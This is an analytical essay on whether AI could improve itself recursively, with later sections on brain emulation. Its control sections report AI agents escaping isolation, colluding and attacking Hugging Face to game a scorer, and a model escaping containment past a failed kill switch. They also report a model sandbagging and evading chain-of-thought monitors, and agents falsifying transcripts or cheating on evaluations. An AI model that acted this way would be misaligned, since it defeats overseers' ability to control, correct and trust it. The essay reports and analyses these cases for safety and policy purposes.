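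OpenAI similarly says that, by its own measurements, it reached its goal of an automated "research intern" in September 2026. It defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August its research staff were using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for every day of human work. This ratio measures use rather than output, because an agent may achieve more or less in an hour than a person. In over half of the agents' successes on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, people had to step in at least once. Very little of the agents' output was high-level planning.

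### What happens when nobody sets the target

In most of these measurements, a person had defined the goal before the AI began. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues tested agents without that help in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). They gave the agents the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public, so the agents could not look up the answers. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, further credit for experiments and free use of the web. The original authors then graded the agents' papers as they would grade any conference submission.

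The agents did all the engineering without human help, and they proposed directions much like those the human authors had taken. They tested these ideas on small datasets they had assembled by hand or generated artificially, and they presented weak negative results as substantial findings. Both runs dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and ended with more than half of the $3,000 unspent. The agents asked other AI systems to review their drafts. No review recommended acceptance over dozens of revisions, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. The authors scored one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1, both clear rejections. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, in OpenAI's agent software for that model, nearly every failure recurred.

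Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew they were reading AI-written work and had their own preferred way of answering the question. Stronger models have also come out since. But the failures fit the companies' own reports that people are still better at judging what matters and when to abandon an approach.

People disagree about how much that missing judgement matters. Anthropic argues that AI rarely advances by sudden insight. It says most progress comes from making something bigger, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude does well. It adds that even if Claude never develops good research judgement, each person can steer far more work than before. This is a good argument that research will speed up, but a weaker one that the loop will close. If one part of the work still needs people, their time will limit the speed of the whole process once everything else is fast.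 Anthropic has already seen this happen with code, which Claude produces in such quantity that human review has become a bottleneck.

### METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon is a common measure of how capable AI systems are. METR gives AI systems a collection of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long skilled people need for each. Tasks that take people longer are generally harder for the systems too. METR fits a curve to a system's success rates to find its time horizon, which is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Task length is measured in human working time, so a system with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in minutes. The system also can't necessarily do everything a person can do in two hours, because the measure covers only tasks like those in the collection.

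Anthropic gives time horizons for three models, about a year apart: four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024, about an hour and a half for Claude Sonnet 3.7, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) notes that much of an AI researcher's day consists of jobs that take a person a few hours, such as cleaning data and launching experiments. The best systems' horizons now cover jobs that long.

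A rising horizon doesn't by itself show that AI is improving AI, since spending and staff have been growing too. If AI were already accelerating its own development, the horizon's doubling time should keep falling. Anthropic says it fell from about seven months to about four. But in Anthropic's own three data points, the horizon doubled about every 2.7 months between the first and second, and every four months between the second and third. Three models are too few to show a slowdown, but they don't show acceleration in the last year they cover.

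METR's time horizon measure has not worked for the best models since spring 2026. To find the task length at which a system fails half the time, METR needs tasks that the system often fails, and its collection has too few long ones. For Mythos Preview it could report only a horizon of "at least" 16 hours, which is at the upper end of what it can measure without new tasks. Beyond that, METR can hardly distinguish a horizon of 20 hours from one of 200, so it can't detect a change in the trend now, when one would be most informative.

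### How strong is the feedback?

The growth test from the previous section compares progress with the effort behind it. For AI software, Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of r, the returns to research, between 1.2 and 1.9. Cunningham and colleagues estimate r at about 1. They take algorithmic efficiency to triple each year and assume that research effort triples too, because staff numbers at the leading companies have grown two- to threefold a year and the world's stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold.

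Both growth rates are uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates of algorithmic progress, some of which cover only pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of text. If effort triples each year, these estimates give very different values of r.

| What the estimate covers | Yearly gain in efficiency | r |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of small models | 1.5-fold | 0.4 |
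| Pretraining of the largest models | 2.5-fold | 0.8 |
| Pretraining in general, estimated in 2024 | 3-fold | 1.0 |
| All of training, estimated in 2025 | 3.5-fold | 1.1 |
| All of training, estimated in 2026 | 10-fold | 2.1 |

Effort may also be growing faster than threefold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run its own coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues leave this out because they think such agents still account for a small part of total research spending. Including it would lower r.

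Whether the loop sustains itself depends on both r and how much research effort a better model adds. Cunningham and colleagues measure model capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research organisation Epoch AI combines many tests into one score. Doubling a model's training compute, or the efficiency with which it uses that compute, adds about 4.5 points. At r = 1, the loop therefore sustains itself if 4.5 extra points at least double research effort, an increase of roughly 15 per cent per point.

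The actual figure appears to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, before studies had shown that AI helped engineers at all. If AI has since made Anthropic's researchers four times as productive, as they estimated in the poll, each point has raised their productivity by about 9 per cent. Doubling efficiency would then multiply research effort by about 1.5, and progress would slow down unless outside inputs kept growing.

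This conclusion depends on r. At r = 1.9 the threshold drops to about 8 per cent, so 9 per cent would pass it. But 9 per cent is probably much too high, because the staff's estimate is likely to be inflated and covers only their own work, while research also needs compute for experiments. By one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If companies divide their budgets sensibly, making every researcher four times as productive with the same compute would raise total research effort only about 1.6-fold. That is roughly 3 per cent per point, well below the threshold even at r = 1.9. It also fits Anthropic's statement that its research was not yet going twice as fast.

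These are averages over a period in which the effect was growing. Cunningham and colleagues note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did, so the latest points probably have a larger effect than the average. A calculation for one company could also miss part of the loop. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* shows that when companies share their improvements, the field can be self-amplifying even if no single company is.

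The evidence suggests that AI is speeding up its own development, but not by enough to keep the acceleration going unaided. It gives little indication of how long that will remain true. In a research note for METR (2026), two researchers who co-wrote the economics paper call the calibration very loose and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, warns that an intelligence explosion may be hard either to detect or to rule out in advance. It also finds that almost all empirical information about the automation of AI research comes from what companies choose to publish.

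### Does scarce compute break the loop?

Most of the disagreement about the software loop is over how much the need to run experiments would slow it down. Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 OpenAI used only about 10 per cent of its research compute for the final training of models and the rest for experiments. If a company had a million excellent automated researchers but no more chips than before, the researchers would have to wait their turn to run experiments. They could choose their experiments more carefully, make them smaller and waste fewer runs on bugs, but nobody knows how much this would make up for the shortage of chips. Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate it from how companies had changed their mix of staff and compute as relative prices shifted, but their results were inconclusive.

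AI companies' own reports suggest that a backlog of ideas is already forming. Anthropic says that its staff now come up with far more ideas and projects than they can pursue. OpenAI calls compute a "gating factor" that may become more important as other bottlenecks disappear. The number of experiments per researcher at OpenAI reached a record in August 2026, but its supply of compute had also grown a lot, so the record doesn't show that agents could have raised the number without more chips.

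A second worry is that better methods may need more compute to be of any use. Researchers have found that algorithmic progress has been faster for large models than for small ones, as the table above reflects. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the consequence with an extreme case:

C = min(A, T) · T

C is capability, A is the quality of the methods and T is training compute. As long as A is smaller than T, a better method raises capability in proportion. Once A exceeds T, better methods don't raise capability until the company gets more compute. If T stays at 10, capability can't exceed 100, however good the methods become. In that case, automating all the researchers would produce one burst of progress, which would then stop.

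The same finding can also be read in a way that makes the loop more plausible. Compute has been growing fast for years, so researchers have looked for methods that work well at large scale and had little reason to look for others. If the supply of chips were fixed, people or AI systems might look for methods that get more from small training runs, as university groups already do. If so, the past pattern reflects companies' incentives, which a compute shortage would change.

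Progress could also stall because AI helps with only some parts of the work. Suppose training involves two processes that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cut that process's compute to zero, training would become only twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as in making a program run faster. New kinds of model are harder to check because their value may only appear at full scale. Progress would therefore probably come in spurts, each of which ends unless AI starts to help with the next bottleneck. AI could also become very good at the narrow skills that speed up its own research while improving more slowly at everything else.

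An experiment could settle much of this. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and compare what they achieve. A cheaper alternative is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If doubling the researchers alone achieved almost nothing, the software loop would be unlikely to work.

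### The slower loops through chips and factories

If compute runs short, AI might help make more of it. In the chip-technology loop, AI systems research and design better chips, which then run better AI systems. In the chip-production loop, AI and robots also help build and run the factories. Both loops would ease the compute shortage that threatens the software loop, but neither can move as fast as software, because a new chip design must be tested and manufactured before it can be used, and a new factory takes years to build.

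Profits from AI could also drive a feedback loop, even if AI contributed nothing to research. *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, published by the careers-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, supposes that a chip costs about $2 an hour to run and does the work of a human professional. The chip could then earn $20 or even $200 an hour, and the profit would pay for more chips. This is already happening in part. AI companies' revenue has grown roughly threefold a year, although investors who expect future revenue still fund most of their spending.

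Cunningham and colleagues treat these economic loops as slower than the software loop. Anthropic names chip manufacture and the electricity grid as possible limits on AI progress. Local opposition is another possible limit, and it led to the cancellation of at least 20 data-centre projects in the United States in the first three months of 2026. A hardware loop might therefore have high returns and still give people years of warning. The loops would have the largest effect together, with software gains arriving first and new chips then allowing those gains to continue past the point where they would otherwise stop.

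### How long one round takes

A complete round of the software loop takes months today, with many smaller gains along the way. Better instructions or tools for coding agents can help researchers the next day. Changes to the later stages of training take longer. A new design for the whole model requires a full training run, which lasts three months or more for the largest models, and people then test the result before they rely on it.

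Automated researchers could shorten much of this, but *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* finds that making research faster can speed up progress without making it self-amplifying. Once research is fast enough, the length of the development cycle becomes the limit. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) finds that capability can head towards infinity at a fixed date only if the time per round rapidly approaches zero, which is very unlikely because training runs and physical experiments take time. The paper also describes growth that is faster than exponential but does not head towards infinity at any fixed date. A software loop with rounds of a few weeks could grow in that way for as long as its compute allowed. Human reviewers, who already struggle to keep up with Claude's code, would then have less time for each new model than for the one before.

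## What people could still control and understand if AI improved itself

Good's condition was that the first ultraintelligent machine be docile enough to explain how to control it. This is hard to meet because people would have to trust the machine before they could rely on its advice. Vinge thought Good had described runaway self-improvement correctly but had not pursued its most disturbing consequences. He believed such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees.

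### Can people confine a mind that thinks faster than they do?

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, was more hopeful. According to Vinge, he agreed that superhuman intelligences would arrive in the near future, but argued that people could confine them, examine their results and use those results safely. The plan wouldn't require people to understand the machine, because checking an answer is often easier than finding it. A mathematician, for example, can follow a proof she would never have thought of.

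Vinge considered it impractical to confine a self-improving AI. He asked readers to imagine being locked in at home, with only a limited data link to masters who think a million times more slowly. He had little doubt that the prisoner would find a way out within some years, which would be only minutes for the masters.

Extra time to think helps a confined AI escape only if its confinement has a flaw or the people guarding it can be persuaded. Both depend on what they want the AI to do. If they ask only for mathematical proofs and check each one with a simple program, the AI has little to exploit. An AI that does AI research is much harder to confine, because it has to run code on many computers and change the programs that will train its successor. Drexler's plan is therefore weakest for AI research, the case that matters most for an intelligence explosion.

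Developers could also build rules into the machine. Vinge objected that any rules strict enough to work would make it clearly less able than versions without them, so human competition would favour the more dangerous versions. He expected bans to fail because anyone who obeyed one would only let somebody else develop the technology first. This argument holds where safety reduces ability, which it doesn't always do. Customers also want systems that stay within their instructions. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says that Anthropic, which he heads, has tried to get AI companies to compete on safety.

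The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy goes further than Vinge in *On Controllability of AI* (2020). He reports general agreement that locks, shut-off switches and tripwires are at best temporary measures against a superintelligence, and concludes that nobody can fully control advanced AI, even by shaping its goals. His standard is very demanding because he considers the worst case, a superintelligence that improves itself, and holds that partial safety doesn't count as safety when extinction is possible. He also quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's warning that calling the problem unsolvable is a claim about every approach anyone will ever think of. Even if Yampolskiy is right that perfect safety is impossible, his conclusion doesn't establish whether the remaining risk is tiny or overwhelming.

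### Why a chain of successors is harder to control than one system

Developers can study a single system for as long as they like and correct the faults they find. Under recursive self-improvement, each system helps make the one that replaces it, so even if the first were docile, later ones might not be. Yampolskiy cites an argument by the economist Joshua Gans that if people have trouble controlling an AI more powerful than they are, an AI that switches on a more powerful AI has the same trouble.

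Errors can pass from one generation to the next because a model may write its successor's training data, grade its answers and design its tests. If the model's standard of good behaviour is wrong, the same mistake can enter all three, and the tests will miss what the training got wrong. Suppose each handover has a 98 per cent chance of leaving the system's goals acceptable, and nobody repairs any faults. The chance that the goals are still acceptable is then 67 per cent after 20 generations and 36 per cent after 50. If each generation's checks remove old faults faster than new ones arise, later generations become safer instead. The quality of the checks therefore matters at least as much as that of the first system.

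Human checking also takes time. A three-month review can cover every model if a new one appears every three months, but only about one in six if a new one appears every two weeks. People could have AI systems do the reviews, but would then have to check those systems. The new methods may become too complicated for people to follow, and extra time would then help less.

### The incident of July 2026

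In July 2026 OpenAI tested the hacking skills of tens of thousands of AI agents, which it meant to keep isolated from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them had made contact and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files within a week. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Many of the agents had received impossible tasks by mistake and were looking for another way to get a passing score. METR concluded that the agents attacked mainly to find out how the automatic scorer worked. The agents acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned tasks, but they took part anyway.

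Vinge's prisoner needed to think a million times faster than the guards. These agents had no such advantage, but confinement still failed because they were numerous and persistent and the test environment had weaknesses. This supports Vinge's conclusion more than his reasoning. Drexler may still be partly right, because engineers can repair ordinary weaknesses. The incident also shows that an aim nobody intended can spread through hundreds of agents in a few days, and a company that automated its research would run similar numbers of them. It is not evidence that bad goals pass from one generation to the next, because the agents were not building successors.

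People were slow to find out that AI models had broken into companies. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that Hugging Face detected an intrusion about a week before OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible. Google disclosed in September that its Gemini model had broken into three companies during a test in May. Anthropic found three such cases of its own after reviewing 141,000 past test runs.

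Working out why an incident happened takes longer still. Three outside investigators spent six days at OpenAI, with over a thousand very long transcripts to analyse. They delegated much of the work to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. About 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated contained passages that the agents had falsified, all on a small scale. The Decoder reports that, according to METR, a full investigation of such an incident, including its causes in training, could take weeks or months. If each round of self-improvement took a few weeks, a model could help build its successor before anyone knew what it had done.

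### Reading a model's reasoning

Investigators could reconstruct the agents' motives because current models write out much of their reasoning before they act. Researchers call this text the chain of thought, and companies use other AI systems to scan it for signs of trouble. In 2025 several OpenAI researchers, including chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, co-wrote a paper in which they described such monitoring as valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo.

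A year later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra, reported that this method was less reliable for Astra than for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what appears in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there. In tests it could deliberately underperform without being detected, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors during sabotage tasks. These results come largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring, so they measure what it can do, not what it tends to do. OpenAI found no sign that the model hides coded messages in ordinary-looking text.

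OpenAI also reports that Astra is better aligned than Sol, meaning it behaves more as its developers intend. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Astra could be better aligned, but the flag count is harder to trust to the extent that it depends on what models write in their reasoning, because a model that reveals less will receive fewer flags even if it behaves no better. OpenAI concludes that it needs ways to audit models without relying on the chain of thought.

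Future designs could make the problem worse. Astra uses a looped Transformer, which passes information through the same layers repeatedly, so the model can do more of its thinking without writing anything down. According to Fortune (2026), several safety experts worried less about Astra's own reasoning than about the precedent, since other companies might extend the technique until people could read none of a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting group, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard. Self-improving AI is another reason for a standard, because automated researchers scored only on efficiency would adopt unreadable designs whenever those were more efficient. To avoid this, people would need to include readability in the score.

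### Can AI keep its successors aligned?

If AI speeds up capability research, it may also speed up alignment research. Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested this on ten known failures, including deception, flattery of users' mistaken beliefs and compliance with disguised harmful requests (*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, 2026). For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours devising training methods and trying them on a small open model. One attempt took about half an hour of training on a single chip. The agents could see their scores on three to five benchmarks, and the researchers kept another benchmark hidden.

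The best methods reduced all ten failures, including on the hidden benchmark, and still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. A group of 28 experienced safety researchers had submitted ideas for seven of the failures, and the agents beat the best of those ideas on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favours the agents because they could learn from each attempt and the researchers could not. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 noisy scores, so some of their lead is probably luck.

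Another experiment came closer to a self-improving chain. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 align an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 found a set of some 2,400 training examples with which the early Opus model scored 65 per cent on an alignment audit. The released version, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72 per cent. A model can therefore do useful alignment work on a stronger successor. But the two models were only 2 points apart on the Epoch Capabilities Index, less than half of what one doubling of training compute adds. The audit also covered only the ten failures that Sonnet 5 was trying to fix, whereas models in a long chain would have to deal with failures that nobody has yet listed.

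Chen and colleagues warn that alignment may improve more slowly than capability, because feedback on capability is easier to get. Some of the harder alignment failures may show up only when a model works for days, so researchers could test far fewer ideas than with half-hour runs. If alignment does improve more slowly, automating research on both would widen the gap between what models can do and what people can safely let them do.

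The researchers also faced the review problem on a small scale. The agents produced 1,601 methods, far more than people could check by rerunning them, and the methods grew more complex as each run went on. Claude Opus 4.8, the same model that powered the agents, reviewed the suspicious cases and confirmed cheating in 39 of them. In most of these, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. None of the methods reported as successes came from cheating, though the researchers note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

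### Pauses and speed limits

Developers stopped some of their work in 2026. ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused part of its training after the July cyberattack. In August OpenAI was still holding back many jobs that involved Astra until they met a stricter security standard, and it was moving safety research to the new environments first. It paused training again in September after an internal research model escaped from a restricted training environment. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that a kill switch also failed. Later that month OpenAI halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

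Anthropic postponed the first long stage of its next model's training from November to January at the earliest. The company used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues, though no incident had prompted the delay, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*.

These decisions suggest that companies can show some restraint despite competition, but the restraint was partial and the companies set the terms themselves. Pausing would also set a company back further if AI sped up research. If research ran at four times its present speed, a six-week pause would let a rival gain about half a year of progress at today's pace. Anthropic already warns investors that pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures*, 2026). Amodei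 calls a complete stop "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first (Ortutay, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). Vinge made much the same point about competition in 1993.

A slowdown that bound all the competitors would avoid this problem. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes it as a request for tools to slow development if that ever becomes necessary. The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development, according to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). They don't ask anyone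 to slow down yet. Their request implies that people with inside knowledge of the work don't think adequate tools exist.

Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risk of losing control depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can look inside it and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He proposed in November that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day waiting period as an experiment.

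Such a wait sets a minimum length for each round of the loop. Even if training took no time, a 90-day wait would allow only about four rounds a year, while a 14-day wait would allow 26. The mathematician Olle Häggström considers 14 days absurdly short. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that a runaway would need six more generations of Claude. In that case, Anthropic's 14-day rule would add 84 days, and a 90-day rule would add about 18 months. Anthropic can also keep using the previous model for the same research during the wait.

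Outsiders would struggle to check whether a company kept to such a rule. The rule exempts safety work, and Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that Anthropic itself decides what counts as safety work. Amodei wants independent evaluators with "employee-like access" inside AI companies. An earlier review by METR, which had access to internal data and staff, gives some idea of how much such evaluators could tell the public. METR found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year before, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic founder, accepted that the redactions make the work harder for others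 to check, but said that publishing the details could show other developers how to go faster.

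## Brain emulation: what has to be scanned, modelled and run

Nobody has yet emulated a brain, which is the first step of this route. Even the worm *C. elegans* has no working emulation, though it has only about 300 neurons and biologists published its wiring in 1986. The prospects for emulation have still improved, mainly because scanning brains is becoming much cheaper, but turning a scan into a working mind is less certain than scanning a brain.

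In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom published a technical roadmap for brain emulation, which was then a largely theoretical idea. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) assess the progress since then in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*. They estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on the problem. They divide it into three tasks. The first is to map the brain's structure down to the synapses, the junctions through which neurons signal to each other. The second is to record living neurons to learn how each part behaves. The third is to build a model from both kinds of data and run it, ideally with a simulated body that gives it something to sense and move.

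The roadmap distinguished simulation from emulation, and the 2025 report keeps that distinction. A simulation only has to produce the same outputs as the original, while an emulation has to produce them through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of detail. Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a language model trained on a person's diary. It might imitate the writer's style well, but it would probably make something up if asked about a childhood event that the diary leaves out. An emulation would contain the person's memory of the event, if they had one.

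Nobody knows how much detail a brain emulation needs. Modelling neurons and synapses might be enough, but a faithful model might also need to include hormones, the brain's non-neuronal cells or the states of individual proteins.

### Two ways to scan a brain

The thinnest nerve fibres are about 50 nanometres wide, and some fibres run from the top of the brain to the lower spine. To follow the fibres and see the synapses, researchers need images with a resolution of 10 to 20 nanometres. An ordinary light microscope blurs anything smaller than about 200 nanometres.

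Electron microscopes have produced nearly all synapse-level maps of brains. Technicians preserve a dead brain chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph every slice. Software lines up the pictures and traces each neuron through them, and people correct the tracing. The images show shapes very well but little chemistry. For example, they don't show which receptors a synapse has, and receptors help determine how strongly one neuron affects the next.

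Expansion microscopy enlarges the tissue instead of using a stronger microscope. Researchers soak the tissue in a polymer similar to the absorbent material in nappies. The polymer swells and pulls the molecules apart evenly. After a sixteenfold expansion, two points that were 20 nanometres apart are 320 nanometres apart, and a light microscope can separate them. Coloured antibodies can also mark chosen proteins, so the same scan can record some of the tissue's chemistry.

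Both methods are slow. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that imaging a mouse brain would take 40 to 50 of the latest electron microscopes about five years, or 200 to 250 machine-years. A human brain has 2,400 to 3,000 times the volume, so imaging one at the same speed would take at least 480,000 machine-years.

LICONN, the best expansion method for dense wiring maps, imaged a thousandth of a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex in 6.5 hours. At that rate, one microscope running continuously would cover about 1.3 cubic millimetres a year, so a mouse brain would take some 370 machine-years and a human brain about 900,000. That is no faster than electron microscopy, but expansion methods have more room for improvement. Another expansion system, ExA-SPIM, records data 56 times as fast and costs $175,000 to $250,000, but it resolves only 250 nanometres at best. New optics should bring that to 50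 to 150 nanometres, which is still too coarse. Nobody has built an instrument that combines ExA-SPIM's speed with LICONN's resolution. With such instruments, a human brain would take about 16,000 machine-years, and scanning one in a single year would require $3 billion to $4 billion worth of microscopes at ExA-SPIM's price, before paying for staff, chemicals and data storage.

Either method destroys the brain, so if researchers later found that they had failed to mark an important protein, they could not scan the same brain again. This is a strong reason to complete a whole mouse brain, and probably several, before attempting a human one.

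### Why the price of a mouse brain map fell

For years the largest expense was proofreading, in which people correct the software's tracing errors. The software may split one neuron into several pieces or merge two neurons into one, and either mistake puts false connections into the map. A person needs 20 to 30 minutes to check a fruit fly neuron, and proofreading the first complete map of an adult fly's brain took 33 person-years. A mouse neuron is much larger and can take 40 hours or more. At that rate, checking 70 million mouse neurons would take a million people over a year.

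In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that imaging a whole mouse brain would cost $200 million to $300 million and proofreading would cost $7 billion to $21 billion (cited in Schons, 2026, *Building Brains on a Computer*). The project would take up to 17 years. Schons, who led the 2025 report, says he found brain emulation absurd when he saw such figures. He now thinks about $100 million and five years could be enough for a mouse.

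He gives three reasons. First, expansion microscopy can now enlarge tissue about twentyfold, so cheaper light microscopes can replace electron microscopes. Second, E11 Bio, a non-profit research organisation, can make neurons produce different combinations of 18 marker proteins. This gives each cell something like its own colour, which software can use to match the cell's pieces across gaps in the tracing. In a test on mouse tissue, automatic tracing was eight times as accurate with the markers as with a single colour. Third, Google Research has released PATHFINDER, a program trained on thousands of checked neurons to recognise realistic ones and reject implausible joins. Schons says it cuts human proofreading about eightyfold.

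The $100 million estimate looks optimistic. An eightyfold saving would reduce Wellcome's proofreading bill to between $90 million and $260 million, and imaging with electron microscopes would still cost $200 million or more. Reaching $100 million therefore requires both expansion microscopy and better tracing to work on a whole brain. So far E11 Bio has shown its method on about a hundredth of a cubic millimetre, and a mouse brain is nearly 50,000 times larger. Later in the same essay, Schons puts the first mouse map in the low hundreds of millions of dollars and only the following ones in the tens of millions. Even if he is wrong by a factor of five, the estimated cost has fallen from that of a giant particle accelerator to that of a large telescope.

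| | Fruit fly | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 140,000 | 70 million | 86 billion |
| Largest dense map so far | Whole brain and nerve cord | 1 cubic millimetre, about 0.2% of the brain | 1 cubic millimetre, about a millionth of the brain |
| Raw data for the whole brain | 80 terabytes | 1 exabyte (a million terabytes) | 2 to 2.8 zettabytes (over 2 billion terabytes) |
| Schons's cost for a map, if software does the proofreading | Low hundreds of thousands of dollars | Low hundreds of millions for the first | About $100 billion for the first |

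Schons gets the human figure by multiplying the cost for a mouse by a thousand, so it includes no savings from better machines. Proofreading also has to improve a great deal. In the existing human sample, people spent over 3.5 hours on each neuron they checked, and the original release included only 104 checked cells out of about 16,000. Many of those neurons were fragments because the sample was a thin slab, so complete ones would probably take longer.

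### Why a wiring map is not enough

A connectome, the complete map of a brain's neurons and their connections, shows which neurons can affect each other. A model also needs numbers for the strength of each connection and how quickly each neuron recovers after firing, which a connectome doesn't provide. According to Schons, even one simple digital neuron with a few synapses has hundreds of adjustable values.

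A map of the worm's wiring can leave out much of how its neurons signal to each other. In one experiment, researchers used light to switch on single neurons in the worm's head and watched how the others responded, covering 23,433 pairs of neurons. Signals often travelled in ways the wiring didn't predict, partly because neurons also release chemicals that act on cells they don't touch. The worm has more than 300 of these signalling molecules, called neuropeptides, and Zanichelli and colleagues found no worm model that includes them.

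Recordings from living animals could supply the missing numbers, but no recording has yet captured more than 90 per cent of the neurons in any brain at once.

- In worms, researchers have recorded about half of the neurons, for minutes at a time.
- In young zebrafish, they have recorded about 80 per cent of some 100,000 neurons, roughly once a second.
- In mice, they have recorded up to a million neurons of 70 million, twice a second.
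- In people having brain surgery, a single probe has picked up about 100 neurons at once, usually for 10 to 20 minutes.

The animal recordings track calcium, which enters a neuron when it fires. Calcium levels change too slowly to reveal every signal, and a neuron can fire many times between images.

Critics of emulation often point out that researchers have had the worm's wiring diagram for forty years without producing a working emulation. Schons replies that worms are unusually hard to record. A crawling worm's head swings by nearly twice its own width every second, while its body twists into shapes that tracking software can't follow. This explains the delay, but larger brains are hard to record too. Light scatters in brain tissue, so microscopes can't make out single cells more than about 1.5 millimetres deep, and most of a mouse's brain lies deeper than that. Zanichelli and colleagues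 foresee no technology that could record a whole mammalian brain neuron by neuron.

More recordings alone would not solve the problem either. In one study, neural networks trained on recordings from 284 worms could predict a worm's brain activity about 20 steps (some 15 seconds) ahead. By extrapolation, predicting 180 steps (about two minutes) ahead would take recordings from some 8,400 worms. Different model settings can also produce the same activity, so a good match doesn't prove that the settings are right. To find out which settings are right, researchers have to switch chosen neurons on or off and measure the effect on the rest.

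The 2025 report therefore recommends starting with animals small enough to measure completely. Researchers would scan a fish or fly whose brain activity they had already recorded, and work out how a neuron's shape and chemistry determine its behaviour. They would then apply what they learned to mouse and human brains, where they can scan everything but record very little of the activity. A team from Harvard, Google and the Janelia research campus has nearly completed such a dataset for one young zebrafish. The team recorded 70,000 of the fish's neurons over two hours and then imaged the same brain with an electron microscope.

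A model of the fly's visual system provides some evidence that the plan could work. Researchers took the wiring from scans and set the unknown values by training the model to detect motion in film clips. Its 45,000 neurons then showed known properties of the real cells, such as a preference for movement in one direction. But the researchers knew what this circuit was for, and nobody can specify the task of most circuits in the human cortex that way. Bostrom's view that emulation needs no deep theoretical breakthrough is easier to defend for scanning than for setting the unknown values.

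### Synapses that change

A scan shows a brain as it was at death. In a living brain, synapses grow stronger or weaker over seconds to hours, and over days new ones form and others disappear. Brains store much of what they learn through these changes. A model with fixed synapses might hold a sensible conversation for a minute or two but would form no lasting memory of it. It would be of little use for research, which depends largely on learning new things.

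The rules for how synapses change are hard to measure, because the methods that show a synapse in full detail also destroy it. Researchers can't image the same synapse this way before and after an animal learns something. They can stimulate cells in a dish and compare samples fixed at different times, and they have formulas that fit many such experiments. It is uncertain whether the formulas hold in a working brain, with its hormones, sleep and constant background activity. Zanichelli and colleagues found no substantial dataset on how synapses change even for young zebrafish, one of the easiest animals to observe.

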